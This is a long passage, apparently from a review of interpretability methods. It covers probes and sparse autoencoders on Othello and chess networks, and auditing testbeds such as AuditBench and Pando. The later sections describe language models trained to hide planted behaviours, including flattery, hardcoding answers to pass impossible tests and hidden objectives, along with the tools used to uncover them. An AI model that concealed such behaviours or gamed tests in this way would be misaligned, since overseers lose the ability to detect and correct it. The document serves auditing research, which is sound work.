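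None of these checks shows that the network uses the variable. Interventions can show this, but they don't fully explain the mechanism. A common account, repeated in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that the network updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly, and the earliest layer at which the correct moves could be read off. From about the middle of the game, the moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the whole board. Edits to the board representation in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for no edit. The network therefore seems to use the board representation throughout the game, but it may also have a shortcut for late positions, when few tiles are empty and a simpler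 test may be enough to identify the legal moves.

### Later Othello networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction for the next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

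Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes because probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a network arranges information as a whole, so they compared models with each other instead. For two models with activations F₁ and F₂ on the same games, they looked for a matrix W that brings WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. They did this both with and without information about which activations came from the same point in the same game. Across seven pairs of models, the cosine similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%, though the abstract reports up to 99% accuracy.

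Yuan and Søgaard consider this "considerably stronger evidence" for a represented board than the earlier probes, but it is probably weaker. The method never compares the activations with a board, so a high similarity might mean only that both models encode how far the game has progressed. The models they aligned had also trained on only 20,000 games each. On random games, Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2%, when about a third of their top predictions were illegal. In the positions Yuan and Søgaard illustrate, the tile whose embedding is closest to that of the predicted move is next to it on the board, which is better evidence of spatial structure.

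Direct tests have supported the relative encoding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear encoding of the board generally strengthens with depth in deeper networks, and that editing it at certain layers changes the predicted moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the rules, with some networks trained on a mixture of games. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate for every variant, but less accurate at early layers and in the mixed networks. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes alongside sparse autoencoders to study rule violations in the original Othello-GPT.

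### Which part was unanticipated

Li and colleagues anticipated the board and the state of each tile, which they had written down as labels, but those labels did not include the relative encoding of discs as "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues describe the choice of black and white as an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They add that the relative encoding is perfectly sensible in hindsight because the game is symmetric. A legal move must enclose the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour they play, so a network with a relative encoding needs only one rule for both players.

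The successful probe confirmed this encoding rather than discovering it, because Nanda and colleagues had chosen "mine" and "theirs" as its labels before training it. The unanticipated part came earlier, when Nanda thought of labelling the discs differently.

Training can improve how well a probe assigns the analyst's labels, but it can't add a label or change what one means. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that the network linearly encodes which tiles the latest move has flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. They call this encoding unexpected because a transformer doesn't have enough layers to build up the board by applying each move's flips in turn. To find it, they first had to label every tile as flipped or not flipped.

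A probe can reveal structure by failing. Linear probes for black and white did badly while nonlinear ones did well, so the activations had to encode the colours in some form that a weighted sum could not read. If an analyst trained a linear probe for black and white only on positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" would coincide. The probe would then get the colour of almost every disc wrong on positions where white is to move. This reversal would point more directly to a relative encoding, even though the analyst had never named one.

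Failures can suggest new hypotheses, but the analyst still has to think of the explanation. Li and colleagues saw the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes and concluded that the representation was nonlinear. The failure was also informative because Othello-GPT is a planted testbed. A network that almost never predicts an illegal move must keep track of something equivalent to the board, so a poor score suggested that the probe or its labels were wrong. When a probe for deception fails on a language model, the analyst has no such guarantee, because the model may not represent deception at all.

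## Unsupervised features graded against a prepared list

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without naming any variables in advance, but they still need a way to judge its features. Reconstruction error and sparsity measure only how well the autoencoder has minimised its own loss. From 2024, several researchers therefore returned to Othello networks, where they could compare features with the true state of the board. They each listed board properties and counted how many had a matching feature. This method gave credit only for structure the researchers had anticipated, although the autoencoders could learn features that weren't on the list.

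### Nine properties out of 180

Robert Huben, who posts online as Aizi, ran an early test of this kind in 2024. He trained his own network of the same size as Othello-GPT on 640,000 random games. He then trained linear probes at layer 6 to tell whether each tile was empty, "mine" or "theirs". A probe gives each tile three scores, a, b and c, one for each state. To measure how well it detects a single state, Huben compared that state's score with the average of the other two:

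a − ½(b + c)

Three states for each of 64 tiles make 192 such detectors, and 180 of them had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 were all for the four centre tiles. Huben used the 180 as his list and named them "called-shot" features, because he had said in advance what the autoencoder should find.

His autoencoder had 1,024 features, twice the length of the activation vector. He tested every feature as a detector of every tile state and again required an AUROC above 0.9. Only nine of the 180 tile states had a feature that met this threshold, and all nine were about whether a tile is empty. The best feature for detecting a disc's owner reached 0.86, on a corner tile.

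Whether a tile is empty and who owns a corner disc are the easiest properties on the list. A tile is empty until it appears in the list of moves, and a corner disc can't be flipped, so it always belongs to whoever played it. For discs that can be flipped, the best feature reached only 0.83.

Huben trained the autoencoder ten times, changing the random starting weights and the order of the data. The successes clustered each time in the corners and in the ring of tiles around the centre, so the shortage was not an accident of one run. This first version used the same weights to read features from an activation and to rebuild the activation from them. Readers then suggested untying these weights and using earlier layers. With both changes, the count rose to 33 of 180.

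The experiment had weaknesses. Huben's network predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and his probes misclassified 10% of tiles, compared with 0.4% for Nanda and colleagues. A network that has learned the board poorly may not store it well either. However, another group told Huben it had found very similar results at layer 6 of the original network.

The autoencoder may also have needed more training. It left 17% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and one reader suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data. Huben did not check whether the network still predicted legal moves when he replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Some of the missing properties may therefore have been in the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

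Even a well-trained autoencoder might have few features for single tiles. Suppose two tiles often hold "my" discs at the same time, and the network represents them with perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂. An autoencoder with one feature per tile reconstructs d₁ + d₂ using two strengths of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2α. A single feature along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 gives an equally exact reconstruction with one strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. If the discs occur together often enough, training will favour the feature for the pair. That feature would detect either tile poorly, because it doesn't separate the cases where only one of them is "mine".

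Huben came across a feature of roughly this sort. It was a poor detector of every tile state, but its activation strengths fell into distinct groups. On the boards where it was most active, five tiles in a line, F2 to F6, were all white. It responded more weakly when E2 to E6 were all white. Lines of five were not on the prepared list, so the feature did not count toward the nine. Huben inferred this pattern from a few boards and did not measure it. He left the great majority of his features unexamined because he found Othello boards much harder to read by eye than text.

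### The dispute over ontology

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of categories into which a network divides its subject. He argued that a linear probe can read a tile's state even if the network has no separate unit for that tile. To justify expecting one feature per tile, an analyst would need to know a good deal about how the network chooses its moves, and nobody did. He thought it was a stretch to say that the autoencoder had failed just because it didn't return what people expected.

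Bloom thought it reasonable to expect features for whether a move is legal. Huben had looked for such features, but the results were hard to interpret. A legal move is always on an empty tile, so a feature for an empty tile also scores fairly well as a detector of legal moves.

Huben agreed that analysts can't choose the ontology, and replied that this was what interested him. A network might have one set of categories people understand and another alien to them. An autoencoder might then return many interpretable features and still miss the categories people understand. He was thinking of much more capable AI systems, where an analyst could mistake a large collection of readable features for a complete account.

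The interventions on Othello-GPT are evidence against a strong version of Bloom's objection. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's moves by adding the direction for a single tile, so tile states are not just categories that people find salient. But as the example of the two tiles shows, the network can use a direction even when an autoencoder has no separate feature for it. Huben's count is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a particular variable will have its own feature, but it is much less informative about whether the other features describe the network well.

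Bloom also predicted that if the autoencoder had learned combinations of tiles, several features together would identify the board state even where no single feature does.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced one metric for single features and another for features in combination in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used the original Othello-GPT and a chess network with the same architecture. The chess network had trained on 16 million human games and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. For each network, they trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders at layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 features.

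Their lists consist of board state properties, which are yes-or-no questions about the board that a program can answer. One chess list has 768 of them, one for each of 12 piece types on each of 64 squares. Another contains strategic concepts such as forks, pins and threatened squares, which Karvonen and colleagues chose from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier work on AlphaZero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, an online summary of the project, puts the total at about 1,000.

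The Othello list has 128 properties, one for whether each player has a disc on each tile. It has no entries for empty tiles, so none of the nine properties that Huben first found would have received credit.

Coverage measures whether each listed property has a feature of its own. Let cᵢ(x) be the strength of feature i on activation x. Karvonen and colleagues count the feature as "on" when its strength exceeds some fraction t of its maximum:

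φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if cᵢ(x) > t · max cᵢ, and 0 otherwise

They try values of t from 0 to 0.9. For each property g on the list G, they find the feature that detects it best, and then average the F1 scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max over i and t of F1(φᵢ,ₜ, g)

A score of 1 means that every listed property has a feature that detects it perfectly.

Suppose a chess feature is on exactly when white has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. The pawn is always there when the feature is on, so the feature's precision for the pawn is 1. If the knight is on f3 in a fifth of the positions with that pawn, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Five such features, each covering a different fifth of the positions with the pawn, would together identify it every time. Coverage for the pawn would still be 0.33, because coverage uses only the single feature with the highest F1.

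Board reconstruction gives credit for the five together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues record which listed properties each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95. They then take another 1,000 games and predict that a property is present if any of its recorded features is on:

P_g(x) = 1 if φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 for any feature i recorded for g, and 0 otherwise

They compare the whole predicted board P(x) with the true board b, and average the F1 scores over the set D of test positions:

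reconstruction = (1/|D|) Σ_x max over t of F1(P(x), b)

These were the best scores for the positions of pieces and discs:

| Game and metric | Sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Autoencoders trained on a chess network with random weights scored only 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for reconstruction, so the scores depend largely on what the network had learned.

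The Othello results support Bloom's prediction. Single features matched the listed properties only moderately well, but simple combinations of features recovered almost the whole board. This doesn't establish why Huben found so few matches, because Karvonen and colleagues used a better network and also used dictionaries (the sets of features an autoencoder learns) that were at least four times as large. The linear probes had labels for every property, so their scores indicate how much information was available.

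Scores for the strategic concepts varied widely. The concept of the player to move being in check had perfect scores for both coverage and reconstruction. For forks, the best coverage was 0.38 and the best reconstruction was 0.13. The linear probe for forks reached only 0.68, so the network may not represent forks linearly, or at all. A low score for such a property may be due to the network or the list rather than the autoencoder.

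Karvonen and colleagues say that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and that the lists may leave out relevant concepts. They also report that many features tracked uninteresting, surface-level properties of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens, which neither metric takes into account. They inspected some features by hand, but did not report how many matched nothing on their lists, or how many of those had a clear meaning.

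The choice of positions also limits the metrics. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated only positions in which white is about to move, which avoids the complication that features usually track "mine" and "theirs". In those positions "mine" always means white, so a feature for white discs and a feature for the current player's discs would receive the same score. The difference between the two was the main surprise in the earlier work with probes.

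The metrics did show differences that older measures had missed. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096, although their sparsity and their effect on the network's predictions were about the same. Part of this advantage may come from how the metrics are calculated, since a larger set of features has more chances to contain a good match for each property.

Later autoencoders did not raise the scores much. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that some features are general and others specific. This design did about as well as four others on the board-game metrics when few features were active at once, and somewhat worse when many were. The metrics can't show whether any of the five designs was better at finding structure outside the lists.

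### A true pattern that adds nothing

A small example shows how coverage treats a correct but unlisted feature. Suppose the list has four properties, one for each corner, and each is present when its corner holds a "mine" disc. The network also represents a pattern that the designer left off the list, a line of five "mine" discs from C2 to C6. The table shows which of the four properties and the line are present in each of eight positions.

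| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 is mine (listed) | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| A8 is mine (listed) | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| H1 is mine (listed) | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| H8 is mine (listed) | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| C2 to C6 are mine (unlisted) | yes | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |

A dictionary has two features, one that detects A1 perfectly and one that detects A8 perfectly. Neither is ever on when H1 or H8 is "mine", so the F1 scores for those two are 0:

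coverage = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5

If we add a third feature that detects the line of five perfectly, it is on in positions 1, 7 and 8. As a detector of A1, it has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.4. Coverage uses the best feature for each property, and A1 already has one that scores 1. The new feature scores 0 for the other three corners, so coverage is still 0.5. Board reconstruction does not use the new feature either, because the feature's precision is below 0.95 for every listed property.

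Coverage would also be 0.5 if the third feature were a copy of the first, or if it were on in positions 7 and 8 for no reason. Coverage would be higher if the third feature were a poor detector of H1, on in positions 4 and 7, than it is with a perfect detector of the line. Precision and recall for H1 would both be 0.5, so coverage would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.625.

Real lists are longer, and an unlisted pattern will often overlap with something on them. The full Othello list has an entry for each tile from C2 to C6, so a feature for the line would help reconstruct those five tiles. It would get credit for the tiles, but the score wouldn't show that the network treats the line as a unit.

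The designer could add the line as a fifth property. The dictionary with three features would then score 0.6. The one with two would score 0.48, because its A1 feature is on in one of the three positions with the line and so detects the line with an F1 of 0.4. But somebody has to notice the line first, and once it is added, it is anticipated structure for every dictionary graded against the new list.

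### Tile stability and rule violations

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes across all eight layers of an Othello network and concluded that the autoencoders give more robust and better separated features.

For tile colour, they trained autoencoders from ten random seeds. From each, they took the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some tile, and mapped how often each tile appeared among them. The maps showed corners and edges at layer 1, and more activity around the centre at layers 2 and 4. For the probes, they counted neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe's, and those maps were more diffuse.

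This is weak evidence that the autoencoders were better, because one set of maps depends on how well features classify tiles and the other on how closely neurons align with a probe. The AUROC threshold was also well below Huben's 0.9.

Du and colleagues also searched for tile stability, which they describe as previously unexamined in this network. A disc is stable if nobody can flip it for the rest of the game. They labelled discs in 104,000 positions with a program that counts a disc as stable if it meets one of three conditions:

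- it is in a corner;
- it is on an edge and next to a stable disc;
- it is in the interior and all eight of its neighbours are stable.

They then looked for features with an AUROC above 0.8 and found most of them at layers 2 to 4. The highest reported score, 0.95, was for a corner.

Stability was a new thing to look for, but Du and colleagues had defined it before they searched, so it was anticipated structure. Their definition is also inaccurate, because the second condition, as they describe it, ignores colour. If black holds a corner and white holds the edge tile beside it, black may be able to flip the white disc by playing on its other side.

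One layer 2 feature that seemed to track the stability of discs might simply detect a disc in the corner. Its AUROC was 0.95 for the stability of a corner disc, and fell steadily from 0.91 to 0.85 over the next five tiles along the edge. Detecting only the corner disc could produce the same pattern, because the program builds up stable edge discs outwards from a corner. Du and colleagues raise this possibility, and note that the results varied between two random seeds. They report only features that passed their thresholds, so their results don't show what the others represent.

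*From States to Dynamics* tested eight types of sparse autoencoder on a different anticipated property, whether a move breaks the rules. Its detector needs no labels. It measures how far the activation travels at each move,

dₜ = ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

and standardises this distance against legal games. It then looks for a change between the few moves before a suspect move and the few from that move onwards. The detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 for illegal moves when it used the original activations, and about 0.75 when it used the feature strengths from the best autoencoder.

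The grading labels cover three violations: playing on an occupied tile, failing to enclose any opposing discs, and moving out of turn. If the activation changed abruptly at a legal move in response to something else about the game, the grading would count that as a false alarm.

### Explaining every feature with a decision tree

To measure coverage, researchers look for the feature that best matches each entry on a list. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead started with each feature and looked for a rule that predicts when it is on, so features that match no rule also show up in the results.

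Zhang used a small six-layer network that had learned Othello on a 6×6 board. When Zhang took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves, 99.62% of them were legal on average. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features at each layer, as well as transcoders, which reproduce the computation of a layer's MLP through a sparse set of features. In a check that Huben had not run, Zhang substituted the output from either kind of model for what it had learned to reproduce, and accuracy fell by at most 0.33 percentage points.

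The rules use about 700 yes-or-no properties that Zhang wrote by hand. They include the contents of each tile, recent moves, the direction of flips, the stage of the game and the number of legal moves. For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about these properties and predicts whether the feature is on. Zhang kept the shallowest tree that reached an F1 of 0.99, or the best one if none did. These are the percentages of features with an F1 above 0.99, with layers numbered from 0:

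| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35.8 | 28.2 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

Features in early layers often had very simple rules. One was on until somebody played on either of two opening tiles. In layer 1, a transcoder feature was on when the board held at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves were legal, with an F1 of 0.96. Zhang had listed disc counts and legal moves separately, but not this combination. A decision tree can therefore reveal some unanticipated structure, provided that the structure consists of listed parts.

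Zhang used interventions to test whether the network relies on these features. At a point in a game when the opponent held a particular tile, Zhang set nine layer 4 transcoder features about that tile to zero. The probability of a move that would be legal only if the opponent did not hold the tile rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while switching off an unrelated feature did not change that probability. This is good evidence that the network relies on those nine features, but all six of Zhang's interventions used the same game.

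Some features had no good rule. To find out whether single trees were too simple, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. If neither method reached an F1 of 0.9, Zhang labelled the feature "Feature Insufficient", meaning that the 700 properties were inadequate to describe it. 13.1% of transcoder features (roughly 750) and 20.0% of autoencoder features (roughly 1,400) received this label. The proportion rose with depth.

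Zhang went further than the earlier studies by counting the features that matched nothing and reporting where they were. But Zhang did not work out what these features represent, and the label implies one explanation for why they lack a good rule. A feature can also lack one because it is a mixture with no clear meaning. Zhang argues that the reconstructions are accurate enough to attribute the unexplained features to the network's own representations. Accurate reconstruction does not establish this for any particular feature, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

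A tree can fit a feature well without making it understandable to people. In layer 5, 70.8% of transcoder features had an F1 above 0.9, but Zhang says most of their rules came from deep, complicated trees that people could not really follow. Zhang also excluded features that were on in fewer than three sampled positions, which was too little data to fit a tree. If the network represents something rare that nobody has thought of, its feature could be among those excluded.

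Zhang recommends writing more expressive properties and expects this to be difficult for the later layers. An analyst might find new properties by examining the positions where the unexplained features are active, as Huben did when he noticed the line of five white discs.

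## Searching for a hidden behaviour or rule whose kind is known

Someone auditing a language model for hidden problems usually has some idea of what a problem would look like, but has no list to check against, unlike the researchers who graded Othello features against lists they had written. Two testbeds from 2026, AuditBench and Pando, imitate this situation. The designer plants one behaviour or rule in each model, and the analyst knows that it exists and roughly what kind it is. This is the middle of the five levels of specification.

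### What the AuditBench investigator knows

Each AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that identifies itself as PRISM-4, a model from a fictional company. Sheshadri and colleagues trained in each of the 14 behaviours by two methods, using either conversations that display the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They paired each method with each of two kinds of concealment training, making four versions of every behaviour.

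The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model. It can talk to the target, change the target's standing instructions and, in most settings, use one additional tool. It submits ten predictions after writing 25,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts the run as a success if any prediction strongly implies the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools and ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set.

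The investigator's instructions state that the designers have inserted a specific misaligned behaviour, that it is reproducible, and that it would matter in deployment. Reminders during the run repeat that the behaviour exists. The instructions also rule out several things, including ordinary refusals, responses to standard jailbreaks, and "garbled text, gibberish, or formatting artifacts".

*Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same investigator for a narrower kind of target, hidden preferences such as a liking for owls or Fanta. The auditors know that they are looking for a preference, but not whether it concerns animals, drinks or anything else. They succeed only if they name the exact preference. There are a huge number of candidates, but the auditors know to ask about what the model likes.

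### Success rates

With chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. These are the overall rates for some of the tools:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
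| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. A second language model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, and the investigator receives all the continuations. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, text completion was no better than chat alone. The two other tools that use a second model were also no better than chat alone when the investigator had to do that model's work.

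Some of the gain may come from the second model's instructions, which add that the planted behaviour is not harmful or toxic but relates to general worries about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the rates for those models may be inflated.

Success depended heavily on how the designers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a second model reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will often generate a similar one. On the hardest group, trained on conversations, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

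Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any group. The tool listed features that were active on 50 fixed prompts, such as questions about the model's hidden goals. It helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Three other tools each led to 14 or 15 successes on the same model.

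This experiment tested only part of what a sparse autoencoder could reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for the original Llama model, so its features did not come from a model with the planted behaviour. To shorten the output, they had a language model discard features about syntax and then reject groups of features that did not form a specific theme. They instructed it to reject features about the assistant's communication style, although the planted behaviours include flattery and a tone that grows steadily peppier. The filter therefore relied on assumptions about what a finding would look like.

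A later result also shows that success depends heavily on the version of a tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new way of steering towards honesty succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool. A method that changes activations can therefore do very well on AuditBench, but this one works by getting the model to reveal the behaviour in its replies, so the investigator never has to interpret an activation.

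### Evidence that the investigator could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. A language model read each tool's output and a description of the planted behaviour, then judged whether the output would help an auditor who did not know the behaviour. They found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the investigator's success rate.

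The investigator sometimes barely used its tool, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment that they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false reports.

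In other runs, investigators had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code. For the model with the increasingly peppy tone, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

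This part of the gap is the difference between confirming and discovering. The judge only had to check the output against a description of the behaviour, while the investigator had to come up with that description. If researchers had graded the programming feature against a list, as in the Othello studies, they might well have counted it as a success.

### By-products of planting a behaviour

Training a model to have one behaviour can give it others. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviours other than the planted one. It found one they could reproduce, in which some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, and 2,235 of the 2,240 cases came from models that had received one kind of concealment training.

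The cause was a bug in the data. An average of 11.2% of the training pairs for that method trained the model to produce a user's message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On a set of prompts chosen to test for the problem, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. This is strong evidence that the bug was the cause.

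The extra messages were unanticipated structure. An investigator could not have earned credit for noticing them, because the judge had only the description of the planted behaviour. It might not have reported them anyway, since the published instructions exclude formatting artifacts. The scan found them because it checked for problems other than the planted behaviour.

The scan also flagged other behaviours, but none appeared in even 1% of about 17,000 new samples. Sheshadri and colleagues think these behaviours may have been chance outputs.

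They then checked three of the retrained models for further side effects. On average, the models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on four tests of instruction following. Comparisons with the original showed that the retrained models sometimes made unfounded claims, such as about the number of parameters in PRISM-4, went off on tangents, or produced inappropriate content. An investigator who reported any of these side effects would also have received no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that quirks already in the original Llama model complicate the criteria for success.

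An answer key can also list a behaviour that a model hardly shows. Failing to find such a behaviour is weak evidence against an investigator's tools. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) started with AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B, and kept seven after filtering them by how clearly each displayed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen.

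Kane and colleagues then trained a small share of each model's adjustable parameters on examples related to the hidden behaviour. The AuditBench models learned the behaviour faster than the original Qwen did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the parameters could change. An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but has to supply examples of the suspected behaviour, so the method tests an existing hypothesis. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false positives.

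### Decision rules in Pando

AuditBench doesn't limit how much the investigator can ask. If questions alone can reveal the answer, information about the model's internals may have contributed nothing to a successful run with an interpretability tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a testbed designed to control for it.

In one study, 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, were trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from ten named fields, such as brand, price and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. The other scenarios are about choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

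A third of the models learned only the answers. Another third also learned to give the true reason for each answer, and the rest learned to give a false reason based on fields the rule doesn't use. The analyst, GPT-5.1, receives ten random examples with the model's answers and, in most settings, the output of one tool on those examples. It then writes a rule in words. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to the other 90 examples, and the score is the percentage of the model's answers it predicts correctly.

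Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any analyst could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer once everything else is known, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the examples and the explanation already determine the answer, I is zero and the tool cannot help. The limit is generous otherwise, since a gain of five percentage points requires only 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats.

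These are the average scores in per cent, with 90% margins of error of about two points:

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
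| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model had learned to explain itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When it had not, only the two methods based on gradients clearly helped. The gradient method takes the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no",

Δ(x) = logit_yes(x) − logit_no(x)

and measures how strongly this difference responds to a small change in the vector eₜ that represents each input token:

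sₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

The sum of a field's token scores measures how much the field matters to the answer. Relevance patching is a modified version of the same calculation.

The logit lens shows the words that an intermediate layer would predict, and circuit tracing follows chains of features towards the output. To find out why such methods did not help, Zhong and colleagues examined several tools' scores for five of the fields in the car scenario. Which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether that field was in the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. This suggests that logit lens scores mostly reflected what the input was about, while relevance patching scores reflected how the model used it. In a related test on all ten fields, scores from sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance at identifying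 which fields were in the rule. As in AuditBench, these were existing autoencoders for the original model, which had never learned the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that uses only the ten examples and takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, two to four points higher than GPT-5.1 with the same examples. This suggests that knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as the best view of the model's internals, although the program differs from a language model in other ways that could affect the comparison.

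### Grading by prediction

A score based on predictions depends less on the designer's wording than a score based on matching descriptions. Suppose a Pando model approves a film if it is a PG-rated cinema release or an R-rated streaming release. An analyst might write that it approves a film when exactly one of "streaming" and "rated PG" is true. Both descriptions give the same answer for every film, so they receive the same score. In AuditBench, a language model decides whether one description strongly implies another, and the result can depend on how broadly the designer phrased the behaviour.

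Predictions in Pando also have to match the model's answers, not the planted tree. Zhong and colleagues kept models that followed their tree on more than 95% of test inputs, so a model may depart from its tree on a few. If one model also rejected nearly all films from before 1975, an analyst who noticed would predict more of its answers correctly, even though the designer never planted that behaviour.

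The same finding would lower the analyst's F1 score, Pando's other measure, which compares the fields named in the analyst's rule with those in the tree.

Comparing fields is still useful because progress may not show up in prediction accuracy. With trees of four fields and no explanations, every method based on a language model scored between 56% and 61% on prediction. Relevance patching, however, raised the F1 for fields from 34.0% to 56.7%. The analyst had learned more about which fields mattered, but not enough about the exact thresholds to predict many more answers.

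Prediction also depends on the designer's choice of which inputs to test and which part of the output to grade. If a Pando model had picked up an odd writing style, this would not affect the analyst's score, because only the model's "yes" and "no" answers are graded.

### The case for a fixed target, and what it leaves untested

The main advantage of a fixed target is that researchers can compare methods. Before AuditBench, human teams did most of this kind of searching. In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective, but people who know the answer cannot search for it again, whereas an AI investigator can start afresh on the same model repeatedly. Pando also holds the examples and instructions constant, so a difference in score comes from the tool's output and how the analyst interprets it. Zhong and colleagues know every field and threshold in the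 rule, so they could check what each tool had measured. Nobody can do this when the cause of a model's behaviour is unknown.

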